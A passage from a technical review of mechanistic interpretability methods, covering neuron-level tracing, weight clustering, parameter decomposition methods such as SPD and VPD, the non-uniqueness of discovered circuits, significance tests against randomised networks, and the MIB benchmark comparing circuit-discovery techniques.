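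Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap, working with Anthropic, reached a similar view by studying what neurons write instead of what activates them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), they describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active for two unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron promotes the answer "John", but an automatic description of the inputs that activate it doesn't include the name. In their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer.

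### Objections to the neuron view

Many researchers thought that Cammarata's essay claimed too much. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) adds that Nanda thought the essay stretched the word "readable" too far. These reactions came before Goodfire published its measurements in November.

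A more specific reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), tested the sparsity result on other models. It measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. Larger models needed more neurons per token, but these were a smaller share of their total. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, which has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

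inneratom-ai also point out that Goodfire's 92.2% leaves out one expert that processes every token and that Goodfire did not prune. Counting its neurons, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. Choosing the strongest neurons from all the active experts together brings the share down to 12%. The model is still sparse by this measure, but less so than the headline figure suggests.

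The choice of text may also matter. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) asks what prompts Goodfire's results rest on, and calls for the same tests on gibberish, on attempts to get around a model's safety training, and on patterns that the model must learn from the prompt itself. People most need an explanation when a model does something unexpected, and neurons that are easy to describe on ordinary text may behave differently in those cases.

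Both sides may also be partly right about superposition. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream, where many features must share limited space, but not among MLP neurons, where the interference would cause too much noise. If so, researchers could use neurons as nodes for the MLP blocks and would need learned features, if at all, only for the residual stream between them.

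### What tracing neurons would save

The clearest advantage of tracing neurons instead of learned features would be not having to train a feature model. That model adds 425 million weights for GPT-2 Small and 1.8 trillion for Llama-70B, and each new language model needs its own. Error nodes would also be unnecessary, since the neurons are the MLP block itself and need no approximation.

There would also be fewer units to describe. Chen and colleagues note that current feature models contain millions of features, while none of the five language models that Li and Subramani studied has many more than 350,000 neurons. Each description could be reused for every prompt. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that neurons picked by their descriptions, with no further training, steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.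 These neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Tracing might not take any less compute. A feature model limits how many features can be active at once. At 128 per layer, the highest setting that Uddin and colleagues recommend, an 80-layer model has 10,240 active features per token, compared with the 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs. The comparison is rough, because the neurons have to reproduce nearly everything the model does, while the features lose much of it. A single behaviour should also need far fewer neurons than that. But a graph with a backward pass for every active neuron would be impractical for a large model, so the program would first have to score the neurons by attribution and discard most of them.

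Either way, attention and the way neurons combine would remain unexplained. Cammarata accepts that how much these combinations matter is still an open question. Neurons with simple jobs do not make the search easy in general. In the CLIQUE network that Adolfi and colleagues built for their hardness proof, each neuron between input and output represents a single vertex or edge.

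## Finding subnetworks without naming a behaviour first

Nearly every search described so far starts with something to look for, such as the right name, a dog or the answer to one prompt. Researchers can instead divide the whole network into parts and then work out what each part does, which might reveal mechanisms that nobody thought to look for. They have tried grouping the neurons and, more recently, splitting up the weights.

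### Grouping neurons by their connections

The older method treats the network as a graph in which the strength of each edge is the absolute value of the weight. It then looks for groups of neurons with strong edges inside them and weak edges between them. The normalised cut, or n-cut, measures how well a division achieves this. It is the sum of one fraction per group, the total strength of the edges leaving the group divided by the group's volume. The volume is the sum of the edge strengths at each neuron in the group, so an edge inside the group counts twice. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) halves the n-cut, which doesn't affect which division is best.

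Suppose neurons A and C are in one layer and B and D are in the next. The edges A–B and C–D have strength 4, while A–D and C–B have strength 1.

| Division | Strength leaving each group | Volume of each group | n-cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B} and {C, D} | 2 | 10 | 0.4 |
| {A, D} and {B, C} | 8 | 10 | 1.6 |
| {A, C} and {B, D} | 10 | 10 | 2.0 |

Dividing by volume rules out the trivial answer of splitting off a single weakly connected neuron. If the neuron's only edge has strength 0.5, splitting it off cuts very little, but the neuron's volume is also 0.5, so the split adds 0.5 / 0.5 = 1 to the n-cut.

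Finding the division with the lowest n-cut is NP-hard, so spectral clustering solves an easier version of the problem. It uses the eigenvectors of a matrix built from the edge strengths to give each neuron k coordinates. Strongly connected neurons tend to get similar coordinates, and the method then sorts nearby neurons into k groups. This takes no forward passes because it uses only the weights.

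A program can divide any network into groups, so an n-cut means little without a comparison. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) reported modularity in networks after pruning had removed many of their weights. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) divided trained networks into 12 groups and compared each network with 50 copies whose weights had been shuffled within each layer. The trained networks often had a lower n-cut than the shuffled copies, so training tends to arrange weights into groups. But the n-cut doesn't show what a group computes. The method also puts each neuron in exactly one group, although a neuron may take part in several computations.

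### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition removes that restriction by writing the weights as a sum of parts. Several parts can contribute to the same weight, so they can share neurons. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which has three aims:

- The parts add up to the original weights.
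- Each input needs as few parts as possible to reproduce the network's output.
- Each part is simple, which means that it spans few layers and has low rank. (The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it uses. A rank-one matrix reads from one direction and writes to one direction.)

Braun and colleagues call the first aim faithfulness, but it is stricter than the faithfulness of a subnetwork. If the parts add up to the original weights, together they necessarily behave like the original network, but a network with quite different weights might also behave like it.

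*Toy Models of Superposition* describes a small network that stores five features in two dimensions. The network's weight matrix has two rows and five columns, one column per feature. When only one feature is present, the network uses only that feature's column, so a good decomposition would split the matrix into five parts with one column each. Singular value decomposition can't find these parts, because it gives at most two parts for a matrix with two rows.

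APD repeats these steps:

1. Run the original network on a batch of inputs and use gradients to estimate how much each part contributes to the outputs.
2. Add up only the parts with the highest estimates, keeping a number fixed in advance, and run the network with these weights instead.
3. Adjust the parts to reduce the difference in outputs, the gap between their sum and the original weights, and the rank of the parts in use.

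On the five-feature network, APD found all five columns but made them about 11% too small. The method is impractical for larger models because each part is as large as the whole network. Storing 10,000 parts for a model with 67 million weights would take about 2.7 terabytes at four bytes per number. The results also depended heavily on how many parts the researcher chose to keep in the second step.

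### Learning which parts can be removed

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) addressed both problems with a method called SPD. Each part is a rank-one matrix in a single layer. For a matrix with 768 rows and 768 columns, a part takes 1,536 numbers instead of 589,824. Parts that belong together across layers have to be grouped afterwards.

Small trained networks replace the fixed number of parts. For each input, they predict every part's causal importance, g, which lies between 0 and 1. The program then draws a random number r between 0 and 1 and multiplies the part by

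m = g + (1 − g)r

The value of m can be anything from g to 1, so a part with g = 1 always stays whole, while a part with g = 0 can be removed partly or entirely. Training rewards matching the original output whatever values of m are drawn, and a penalty pushes g down. A part should therefore end up with g = 0 only if the network can still match that output when any amount of the part is removed, in any combination with other unimportant parts. Edge Pruning sets a weaker requirement, because its masks record just one set of removals that works.

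The researchers tested both methods on small networks for which they expected a particular answer:

| Network | APD | SPD |
|---|---|---|
| Five features in two dimensions | five columns, about 11% too small | five columns, within 1% of the right size |
| The same, with an extra layer that copies its input | failed | five columns and two parts for the extra layer |
| 100 functions computed with 50 neurons | 100 parts for the output weights | one block of 50 parts for the output weights, always active together |
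| 102 functions, with 51 neurons spread over three layers | struggled beyond two layers | one input part per function in each layer, and one shared output block |

The right answer may not be obvious even for a toy model. Bushnaq and colleagues were initially unsure whether the third network's output weights should form many parts or one block. They now think APD gave the wrong answer because it was set to keep the wrong number of parts. SPD's results on the multilayer networks also varied with the random starting point.

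### Decomposing a whole language model

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) applied a version of SPD to GPT-2 Small, but used only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and one about Tiger Woods playing golf. It warns that when a decomposition covers only a small part of a model, training can write new computation into the unused parts. The decomposition may describe something the original model never did.

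Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decomposed a whole language model for the first time in this line of work. They found that random masks were too weak a test, because the most damaging combinations rarely come up by chance. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), searches for those combinations during training:

1. Run the original model on a batch of text.
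2. A helper network reads the model's activations and predicts the importance of every part at every token.
3. Run the model with random masks, and again with masks that an optimiser has adjusted to make the output as wrong as possible. Both kinds of mask must stay between g and 1.
4. Adjust the parts and the helper to reduce both errors and the gap to the original weights. One penalty keeps importance low, and another discourages parts that matter for many tokens, since such parts may combine unrelated jobs.

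The model was a transformer with four layers and 67 million parameters, a little over half the size of GPT-2 Small. VPD had 38,912 parts available and used about 10,000, of which 205 were needed for an average token. In a separate test, the number of parts in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when the number available increased eightfold. By contrast, transcoders given more features used most of them. This suggests that the number of parts VPD finds depends more on the model and less on the researcher's settings.

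The decomposition requires considerable computation. The parts contain about 121 million numbers, more than four times the roughly 28 million weights they describe. The helper network has about 540 million weights, calculated from its published dimensions. The decomposition used 13 billion tokens, a quarter of the 52 billion used to train the model. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, training the helper alone took about twice as much computation as training the original model. Researchers need to run the decomposition only once per model, but they expect larger models to need larger helpers.

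The result is also only roughly accurate. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the parts with an importance above zero, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, the loss it had after 12% of its training. Removing supposedly unimportant parts can still ruin the output. When they searched for harmful masks, the KL divergence from the original model rose to 0.83 after 20 steps and to 25 after 160.

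Complete resistance to such masks may not be desirable. Unused parts each add a little noise that normally averages out, but an optimiser can keep only the parts whose noise pushes the output in one direction. To resist such masks completely, VPD would have to count all the unused parts as important, and it could no longer separate them from the parts the network uses. How much resistance is enough remains an open question.

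### Working on one matrix at a time

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) decomposes one weight matrix at a time, which made it possible to work with much larger models. Its method, ASPD, trains the parts to reproduce that matrix's output instead of the model's final output. It also trains a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations and pairs each part with one of the autoencoder's features, so the part is active exactly when the feature is.

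The researchers decomposed one matrix in each of GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B, using two billion tokens per matrix. To test whether the parts made sense, they gave a language model four examples that activate a part and one that doesn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. On Gemma-2-2B, it chose correctly 62% of the time for ASPD and 20%, the same as guessing, for VPD. In GPT-2 Small, ASPD also found parts that perform the functions of several kinds of attention head in the known IOI subnetwork, without using that subnetwork in training.

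The gain in scale comes with weaker requirements. ASPD's parts do not have to add up to the original matrix or remain removable in any combination. Cao and colleagues tried adding VPD's versions of these requirements, with mixed or negative effects. A good reconstruction of one matrix doesn't guarantee that the model would still work if every matrix were replaced this way.

### Explaining a part or describing the whole

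The essay *Subsets and quotients in interpretability* likens two ways of simplifying a network to reading one chapter of a book and reading a summary of it. The chapter gives full detail on one part and nothing about the rest, while the summary covers the whole book without the details. The IOI subnetwork is like a chapter, since it explains one behaviour on one kind of sentence. Clustering is closer to a summary. Parameter decomposition falls in between, because it covers the whole network but leaves thousands of parts to interpret.

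One advantage of starting with the whole network is that the search does not have to keep or remove entire attention heads. In the second layer of their model, Bushnaq and colleagues found a query part and a key part that together direct attention to recent tokens. Both are spread over several heads and active on more than 96% of tokens. Activation patching could easily miss them because they work much the same way on the original and the contrasting input.

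Starting with the whole network can also reveal specialised parts that nobody was looking for. VPD found several that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". When the researchers changed the output of one part, the model began to complete emoticons with "o", as in ":o". This confirmed that the part affects emoticons, though the researchers had picked an especially clear case. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects than this edit.

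Searches that start from a behaviour work better when a researcher already has a question about one. Edge Pruning ran on a 13-billion-parameter model, almost 200 times the size of the one that VPD decomposed. A rare behaviour may also be easier to study directly, since it contributes little to the average error that a whole-model decomposition minimises. Researchers who decompose a model still have to search afterwards, because most prompts use hundreds of parts. Bushnaq and colleagues had to choose a behaviour and prune the parts it didn't need before they could trace how the model produced it.

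### What counts as a circuit

That pruning step also shows that researchers disagree about what a circuit is. Given "The princess lost", the model assigns a probability of 0.586 to "her". Bushnaq and colleagues first looked for a small set of parts that still predicts "her" when all the others are removed together, and found six. Some carry the information that a princess is female, and the others detect the verb and make a pronoun more likely. With only these six parts, the probability of "her" rises to 0.895.

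They then required the prediction to hold under harmful combinations of the other parts, and the search kept 150 parts. Under such combinations, the larger set gave "her" a probability of 0.443, while the six parts gave it less than 0.0005. The six are enough to produce the word, but they leave out parts that suppress other continuations.

Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the six-part account is misleading and that much of the literature on subnetworks probably has the same problem. The comparison is a little harsh on earlier methods, because both searches rewarded a high probability for "her" instead of a match with the full model. Conmy and colleagues prefer KL divergence for this reason, and a search that used it might have kept more than six parts.

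The disagreement would remain even with a perfect search. In the network that computes max(0, x) − max(0, x) + x, the smallest faithful subnetwork contains only the last term. VPD's standard would count all three terms as important, because removing only one of the two cancelling terms changes the output. But when either of two routes is enough to produce the right answer, VPD's standard leaves the choice between them arbitrary, because keeping either one passes the test whether the other is on or off.

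Braun and colleagues suggest using "circuit" in another sense, for each part of a decomposition, because each part transforms activations to serve a particular function. Such a circuit belongs to the network and can contribute to many behaviours, whereas the IOI subnetwork is defined by a single task. A search for "the circuit" therefore has no definite target until the researcher specifies whether it must reproduce a behaviour, survive every combination of removals, or describe a reusable piece of the network. Bushnaq and colleagues also doubt that a network has only one correct set of such pieces.

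## How to tell whether a subnetwork is the right one

Even when researchers agree on a definition, several subnetworks may meet it. A faithfulness test shows only that a subnetwork can produce the behaviour. Another subnetwork, made of different parts, may produce it equally well and suggest a different account of how the network works. Researchers have measured how often this happens in networks small enough to search exhaustively and in language models.

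### Every explanation of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of a network are identifiable. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the evidence allows only one value for it. Similarly, an explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that passes the tests.

Their main example is a perceptron with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, trained to compute XOR. It has 18 connections, so there are at most 262,144 subsets of them to try. The researchers looked for explanations in two ways:

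- Starting from subnetworks, they ran each one by itself and kept those that gave the right answer on all the test data. They then listed every way to read the neurons of each subnetwork as logic gates that fit their activations.
- Starting from algorithms, they took a formula for XOR and looked for neurons that could hold its intermediate results. A match had to be perfect. Whenever the researchers replaced those neurons' values with values from another input, the output had to change exactly as the formula predicts.

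XOR has many formulas, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". These two always give the same answer but use different intermediate steps, so at most one of them should describe what the network does.

Méloux and colleagues found 85 subnetworks with perfect accuracy. These had an average of 535.8 interpretations each (45,543 in total), although an illustration in the same paper gives 25. Starting from two formulas, they found 159 perfect matches, including some for each formula. Some of the 85 subnetworks may differ only by an unnecessary part, because the test measured only accuracy. However, the researchers report that preferring the simplest explanations still left more than one.

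They repeated the experiment with other logic gates and with two to five neurons per hidden layer. As the layers grew, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from subnetworks, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. No network had just one subnetwork with just one interpretation. The counts for larger networks are underestimates because they had to skip many of the larger subnetworks.

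Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. Large models may also have fewer explanations, because they perform many tasks and perhaps have less spare capacity for each. But a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid subnetworks in its last few layers alone.

### Competing subnetworks in language models

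A researcher can search a language model for a second faithful subnetwork that differs from the first, although nobody can count all such subnetworks. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, learned a mask for the IOI task in GPT-2 Small, then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing edges. The two resulting subnetworks had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both chose the right name in every test sentence with all other edges set to zero.

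The two subnetworks shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of their combined edges. This overlap is very small, though about twice the roughly 46 edges that two random sets of these sizes would share. After 20 searches of this kind, with an average accuracy above 99%, only 11 edges appeared in every subnetwork.

The test was fairly loose, since a subnetwork only had to give the right name a higher logit than the wrong one. Chen and colleagues found three edges that are right 86.7% of the time. They form a single route from the token embedding through the first MLP block and the value input of one attention head to the output. That head is one of the two negative name movers, which lower the logits of the names they attend to. Its query and key inputs are zero, so its attention cannot depend on what the tokens are. It probably attends equally to every position and so lowers "John", which occurs twice, more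 than "Mary", which occurs once. If so, the three edges get the right answer by a very different method from the full model's.

A stricter target makes the subnetworks found in different runs more alike. Chen and colleagues ran Edge Pruning on IOI from several random starting points. The two least similar subnetworks shared 6.4% of their combined edges when only the right answer was rewarded, and 34% when the subnetwork had to match the full model's predictions for every token.

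Groups of neurons can also have substitutes. Cammarata's essay describes a group of 18 neurons in Qwen3-32B whose removal changed the answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested how much of such a group is necessary, using groups of 12 neurons in three smaller models. A group of 12 has only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all.

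The questions required two steps, such as going from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to its capital, Paris. Yavuz patched in activations from a question about the first step alone. Patching all 12 neurons made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as "France", in 28 of 32 cases. In 17 of those 28 cases, patching either of two subsets with no neurons in common was enough to do this. Such pairs of subsets were more common when the model had been less sure of its answer. These subsets are enough to change an answer, but they may not be enough to produce the original one.

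This kind of redundancy seems to be part of how language models normally work, not just a response to damage. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites evidence that several pathways in Llama-2-7B write the answer in parallel when the model reasons step by step.

### Interventions that separate the candidates

Adolfi and colleagues pointed out that redundancy makes it easier to find a faithful subnetwork but harder to tell which one is right. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) works through the simplest case, an OR gate whose inputs A and B both copy a value X, which is 0 or 1. The subnetworks {A}, {B} and {A, B} are all faithful. Choosing the smallest still leaves {A} and {B}, which are interchangeable, so simplicity gives no reason to prefer either.

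Further tests can show which subnetwork is right. Suppose a researcher sets X to 0 but forces A to be 1. The full network then outputs 1, but {B} predicts 0 because it leaves out A. Forcing B to be 1 rules out {A} in the same way. Only {A, B} predicts every result correctly, so it is the best explanation here, even though it is larger than {A} or {B}.

This works because the network is simple enough that we can see which interventions will help. In a large model, different routes may be active on different inputs, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish them. Until someone does, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the subnetworks that fit the evidence instead of picking one.

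### Comparisons with chance

A subnetwork should do better than a random one, even if it is not the only one that works. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) developed statistical tests for whether a subnetwork preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is concentrated there, and whether the subnetwork is minimal. Of the six published subnetworks they tested, those that researchers had deliberately built into a model came close to the ideal, while those discovered in trained transformers met the criteria to varying degrees.

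Random subnetworks can score above 0 for faithfulness. In *Query Circuits* (2025), they scored about 0.1 to 0.2 on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions, so a discovered subnetwork that scores 0.2 there may be no better than a random one. *Query Circuits* also ablated each discovered subnetwork and ran the rest of the model, which should perform badly if the subnetwork is necessary. Mueller and colleagues caution that the rest of the model may also perform badly when the subnetwork contains only some of the important parts.

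A subnetwork can also pass a comparison with random parts without containing the information the task depends on. In another experiment by Yavuz, setting 12 chosen neurons in Qwen3-0.6B to zero reduced the model's preference for the right capital city by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the chosen neurons' values with those from questions about other capitals also had almost no effect, because their activations hardly changed from one question to the next. Setting them to zero had removed a constant that the model relied on, not information about a particular city.

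A more demanding comparison uses an entire network with random weights. Interpretability methods can return plausible explanations for such networks, even though they have learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a similar result in a 2009 experiment, in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond, because it tested many locations without correcting for their number.

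The proposed remedy is to apply the same method to B randomised copies of the network and calculate

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the real network) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 copies matches the real network's score, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just below the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

The evidence for comparing results against randomised networks so far comes from classifiers that read a property from a layer's activations, not from subnetworks. At every layer of BERT, an older language model, classifiers could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance, but none did significantly better than classifiers trained on randomised copies of BERT. When the task was to identify parts of speech, only classifiers on the middle layers did significantly better. Classifiers can do well on randomised copies because much of the information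 is already in the words and survives random processing.

The computation needed to repeat a subnetwork search on randomised networks depends on the search method. At the speeds that Bhaskar and colleagues measured on GPT-2 Small, 20 repetitions would take seven minutes with EAP and more than four days with ACDC. Logit difference is an awkward score for this test because a random network gives "Mary" and "John" similar logits, and dividing by a difference close to zero would make faithfulness unstable. KL divergence avoids this problem. Researchers can also randomise only some layers or use a partly trained model. Passing any of these tests would show that the method has found something specific to the trained network, but other subnetworks might pass too.

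### Changes of data and settings

A subnetwork is easier to trust if researchers still find it after making small changes to how they search. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) drew 100 new samples from the examples for each of three tasks and repeated the search on each sample. They also paraphrased prompts and changed the settings. In GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, the subnetworks were highly unstable under nearly all of these changes.

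Approximate scores only partly explain why the subnetwork changes from sample to sample. An edge's exact patching score also varied widely between IOI sentences, so its average depends on which sentences are in the sample. A tiny difference in that average can change the subnetwork by moving the edge across the cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.100, an edge that scores 0.101 on one sample and 0.099 on another is in only one of the two subnetworks.

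Chen and colleagues found similar effects from changes that should be irrelevant to the task. EAP selected different edges when they changed the names in the IOI sentences, and ACDC gave different results when they changed the order in which it visited the heads within each layer. Of the edges that ACDC kept in at least one run, 174 of 608 appeared in every run with activation patching, and only 302 of 6,951 did with zero ablation.

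Sometimes a model handles the same task inconsistently. Sun divided addition problems into 64 types by the number of digits in each number, and scored the edges of Gemma-2-2B separately for each type. The edge rankings fell into about five groups, which depended partly on which number was longer. Swapping the two numbers also changed accuracy by more than 20% in some cases. A search that pools all addition problems may therefore mix several of the model's methods.

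Testing a subnetwork on another kind of input tells us little if it was unfaithful on the inputs used to find it. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested an IOI subnetwork that EAP found in GPT-2 from sentences that begin like "Mary and John", where John is the repeated name. Its faithfulness was −0.12 on those sentences and 0.20 on sentences that begin like "John and Mary". Neither score is high enough to show that a mechanism carries over from one kind of sentence to the other.

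### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

With so many choices affecting the result, two methods are hard to compare unless they face the same test. Mueller and colleagues built their 2025 benchmark, MIB, to provide one. Its subnetwork track has four tasks, each with fixed contrasting inputs:

| Task | What the model must do | Contrasting input |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | name the right person | a third name replaces the repeated one |
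| Arithmetic | add or subtract numbers of up to two digits | different numbers |
| Colour questions | answer questions such as "A box is brown. What color is a box?" from four choices | the answers have a different order or different labels |
| ARC | answer school science questions, in an easy and a hard set | the answers have a different order or different labels |

The models are GPT-2 Small, the half-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Not every model can do every task; GPT-2 Small answers only 6% of the colour questions correctly. Arad and colleagues note that the benchmark concentrates on model-task pairs with at least 75% accuracy. Methods submitted to the public leaderboard are evaluated on a hidden test set, which for IOI contains new names and objects.

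Each method scores the edges, and the benchmark uses the scores to build subnetworks of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges. It measures the faithfulness of each subnetwork by activation patching and plots the results as a curve across sizes. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under this curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at 1, and 0 is best.

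For a simplified example, take five points on such a curve:

| Share of edges | 0% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Distance from 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |

Each interval contributes its width multiplied by the average of the values at its two ends:

CPR = 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 1.15 + 0.5 × 1.1 = 1.03

CMD = 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.17

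Faithfulness above 1 raises the CPR but worsens the CMD, so CPR is suited to finding parts that help with the task, and CMD to explaining everything the model does.

Both scores depend mostly on large subnetworks. Sizes from 50% to 100% make up half of the curve, while sizes up to 2%, where many researchers look for subnetworks, make up a fiftieth. If a method recovered nothing with up to 2% of the edges and everything with 5% or more, its CMD would be only about 0.035. Two methods with similar CMDs can therefore find very different subnetworks at the sizes people would try to interpret.

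### Which methods did best

Mueller and colleagues created a test case with a known answer by training a small transformer to perform IOI using a simplified subnetwork they had chosen in advance. The transformer has six layers with four heads each, and training took 70 hours on one H100 GPU. A method's score on this model is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen edge from the chosen subnetwork above a randomly chosen edge from outside it. A perfect ranking scores 1, and guessing should score about 0.5.

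The table shows this score, for which higher is better, and the CMD for three other cases, for which lower is better:

| Method | Planted subnetwork | IOI, GPT-2 Small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Hard ARC, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Activation patching of every edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | too slow |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
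| EAP-IG, one layer at a time | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.37 |
| Integrated gradients on single neurons | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| UGS | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | too much memory |

Most methods that score edges reached 0.71 to 0.81 on the planted subnetwork, but exact activation patching, surprisingly, scored 0.28. Mueller and colleagues suggest that its results are uneven because they had to run it on fewer examples and because it tests each edge separately. But a shortage of examples should move the score towards 0.5, so a score this far below 0.5 suggests a systematic error. Methods that choose neurons instead of edges are at a disadvantage in the benchmark, because including a neuron also means including a share of all the outgoing edges of the component it belongs to.

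Methods that recovered the planted edges well did not always achieve a good CMD elsewhere. Information flow routes did as well as EAP-IG with blended inputs on the planted subnetwork, but far worse on the other models. EAP with mean ablation scored 0.78 on the planted subnetwork, but its CMD for IOI in GPT-2 Small was 0.29, compared with 0.03 for EAP with activation patching. The benchmark uses activation patching to evaluate every subnetwork, which favours methods that also use it during the search.

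EAP-IG with blended inputs had the best average CPR and CMD, though later entries that combine methods have improved on some of its results. Its CPR for IOI in Gemma-2-2B was 3.20, which means that its subnetworks, averaged over the curve, recovered more than three times the full model's preference for the right name. That is an excellent CPR, but such subnetworks would describe the model poorly.

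The benchmark's other track tests whether methods can find where a model holds a concept, by swapping in its value from another input. For the letter of the right answer in the colour questions, these swaps worked in Gemma-2-2B as follows, averaged over layers:

| What the researchers replaced | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Directions trained to hold the concept | 95% |
| Selected individual entries of the activation | 84% |
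| Selected autoencoder features | 73% |
| The whole activation | 61% |

Autoencoder features were generally no better than individual entries in the other tests either. Mueller and colleagues call these entries neurons, but most are in the residual stream, not the MLP blocks. The result is evidence against using these features to locate known concepts, but it doesn't directly support tracing subnetworks through MLP neurons, and it doesn't test subnetworks made of features.

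### Limits of the benchmark

The largest model in the benchmark has eight billion parameters, and the tasks have short answers that are easy to score. A method that works well on these tasks may fail on a larger model or when a behaviour extends over many sentences. The results also depend on the choice of contrasting inputs, because activation patching only detects the effects of differences between the two inputs.

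For ordinary trained models, the benchmark can't measure how much of the true subnetwork a method has missed, because nobody knows what that subnetwork is. The planted model solves this problem, but training may not produce subnetworks as tidy as one researchers designed. Chen and colleagues also object that benchmarks of this kind assume a single correct answer. An edge outside the planted subnetwork counts as a mistake even if it belongs to another subnetwork that performs the task equally well.

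## What happens when methods are combined

No single method did best on every test in the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, and fast methods make different mistakes from slow ones. Researchers have therefore tried combining them. They can use a fast score to narrow a slow search or give it a starting point, or they can average several scores. Repeating one method on resampled data can also show which of its scores are reliable. Most of these experiments used small models and the IOI task, and few had the controls needed to tell which part of a combination helped.

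### Using a fast score as a filter

Gu and colleagues combined edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effect of every edge in a few passes, with Edge Pruning, which learns a mask over the edges. EAP first scores all the edges of GPT-2 Small, and the program discards those with the lowest scores. Edge Pruning then searches among the rest, with starting mask values based on the EAP scores. The researchers ran all three methods on IOI with 200 training sentences and one H100 GPU. Each method removed about 94% of the edges:

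| Method | Time | Accuracy | Logit difference | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 4 s | 0.698 | 3.13 | not reported |
| Edge Pruning | 2,921 s | 0.772 | 3.48 | 0.190 |
| Both combined | 1,579 s | 0.759 | 3.42 | 0.188 |

Accuracy here is measured against the IOI subnetwork that was found by hand. The combination took 46% less time than Edge Pruning, 26 minutes instead of 49, and was about one percentage point less accurate. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that results may vary slightly with the training sentences. They do not report repeated runs, so the small differences between the last two rows may be due to chance.

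The filter was deliberately loose so that it would keep heads that matter mainly in combination. In IOI, four S-Inhibition heads reduce the name movers' attention to the repeated name, but their individual EAP scores are low. EAP removed some of them when used alone to cut the graph to its final size, while the combined method kept all four.

For example, suppose an edge from an S-Inhibition head has the 5,000th-highest EAP score. A subnetwork with 6% of GPT-2 Small's 32,491 edges contains only about 1,950, so EAP alone would drop this edge. An EAP filter that keeps half the graph would retain it, along with about 16,000 others. Mask training then adjusts all the remaining edges together, so it can keep this edge if removing it hurts performance on the task.

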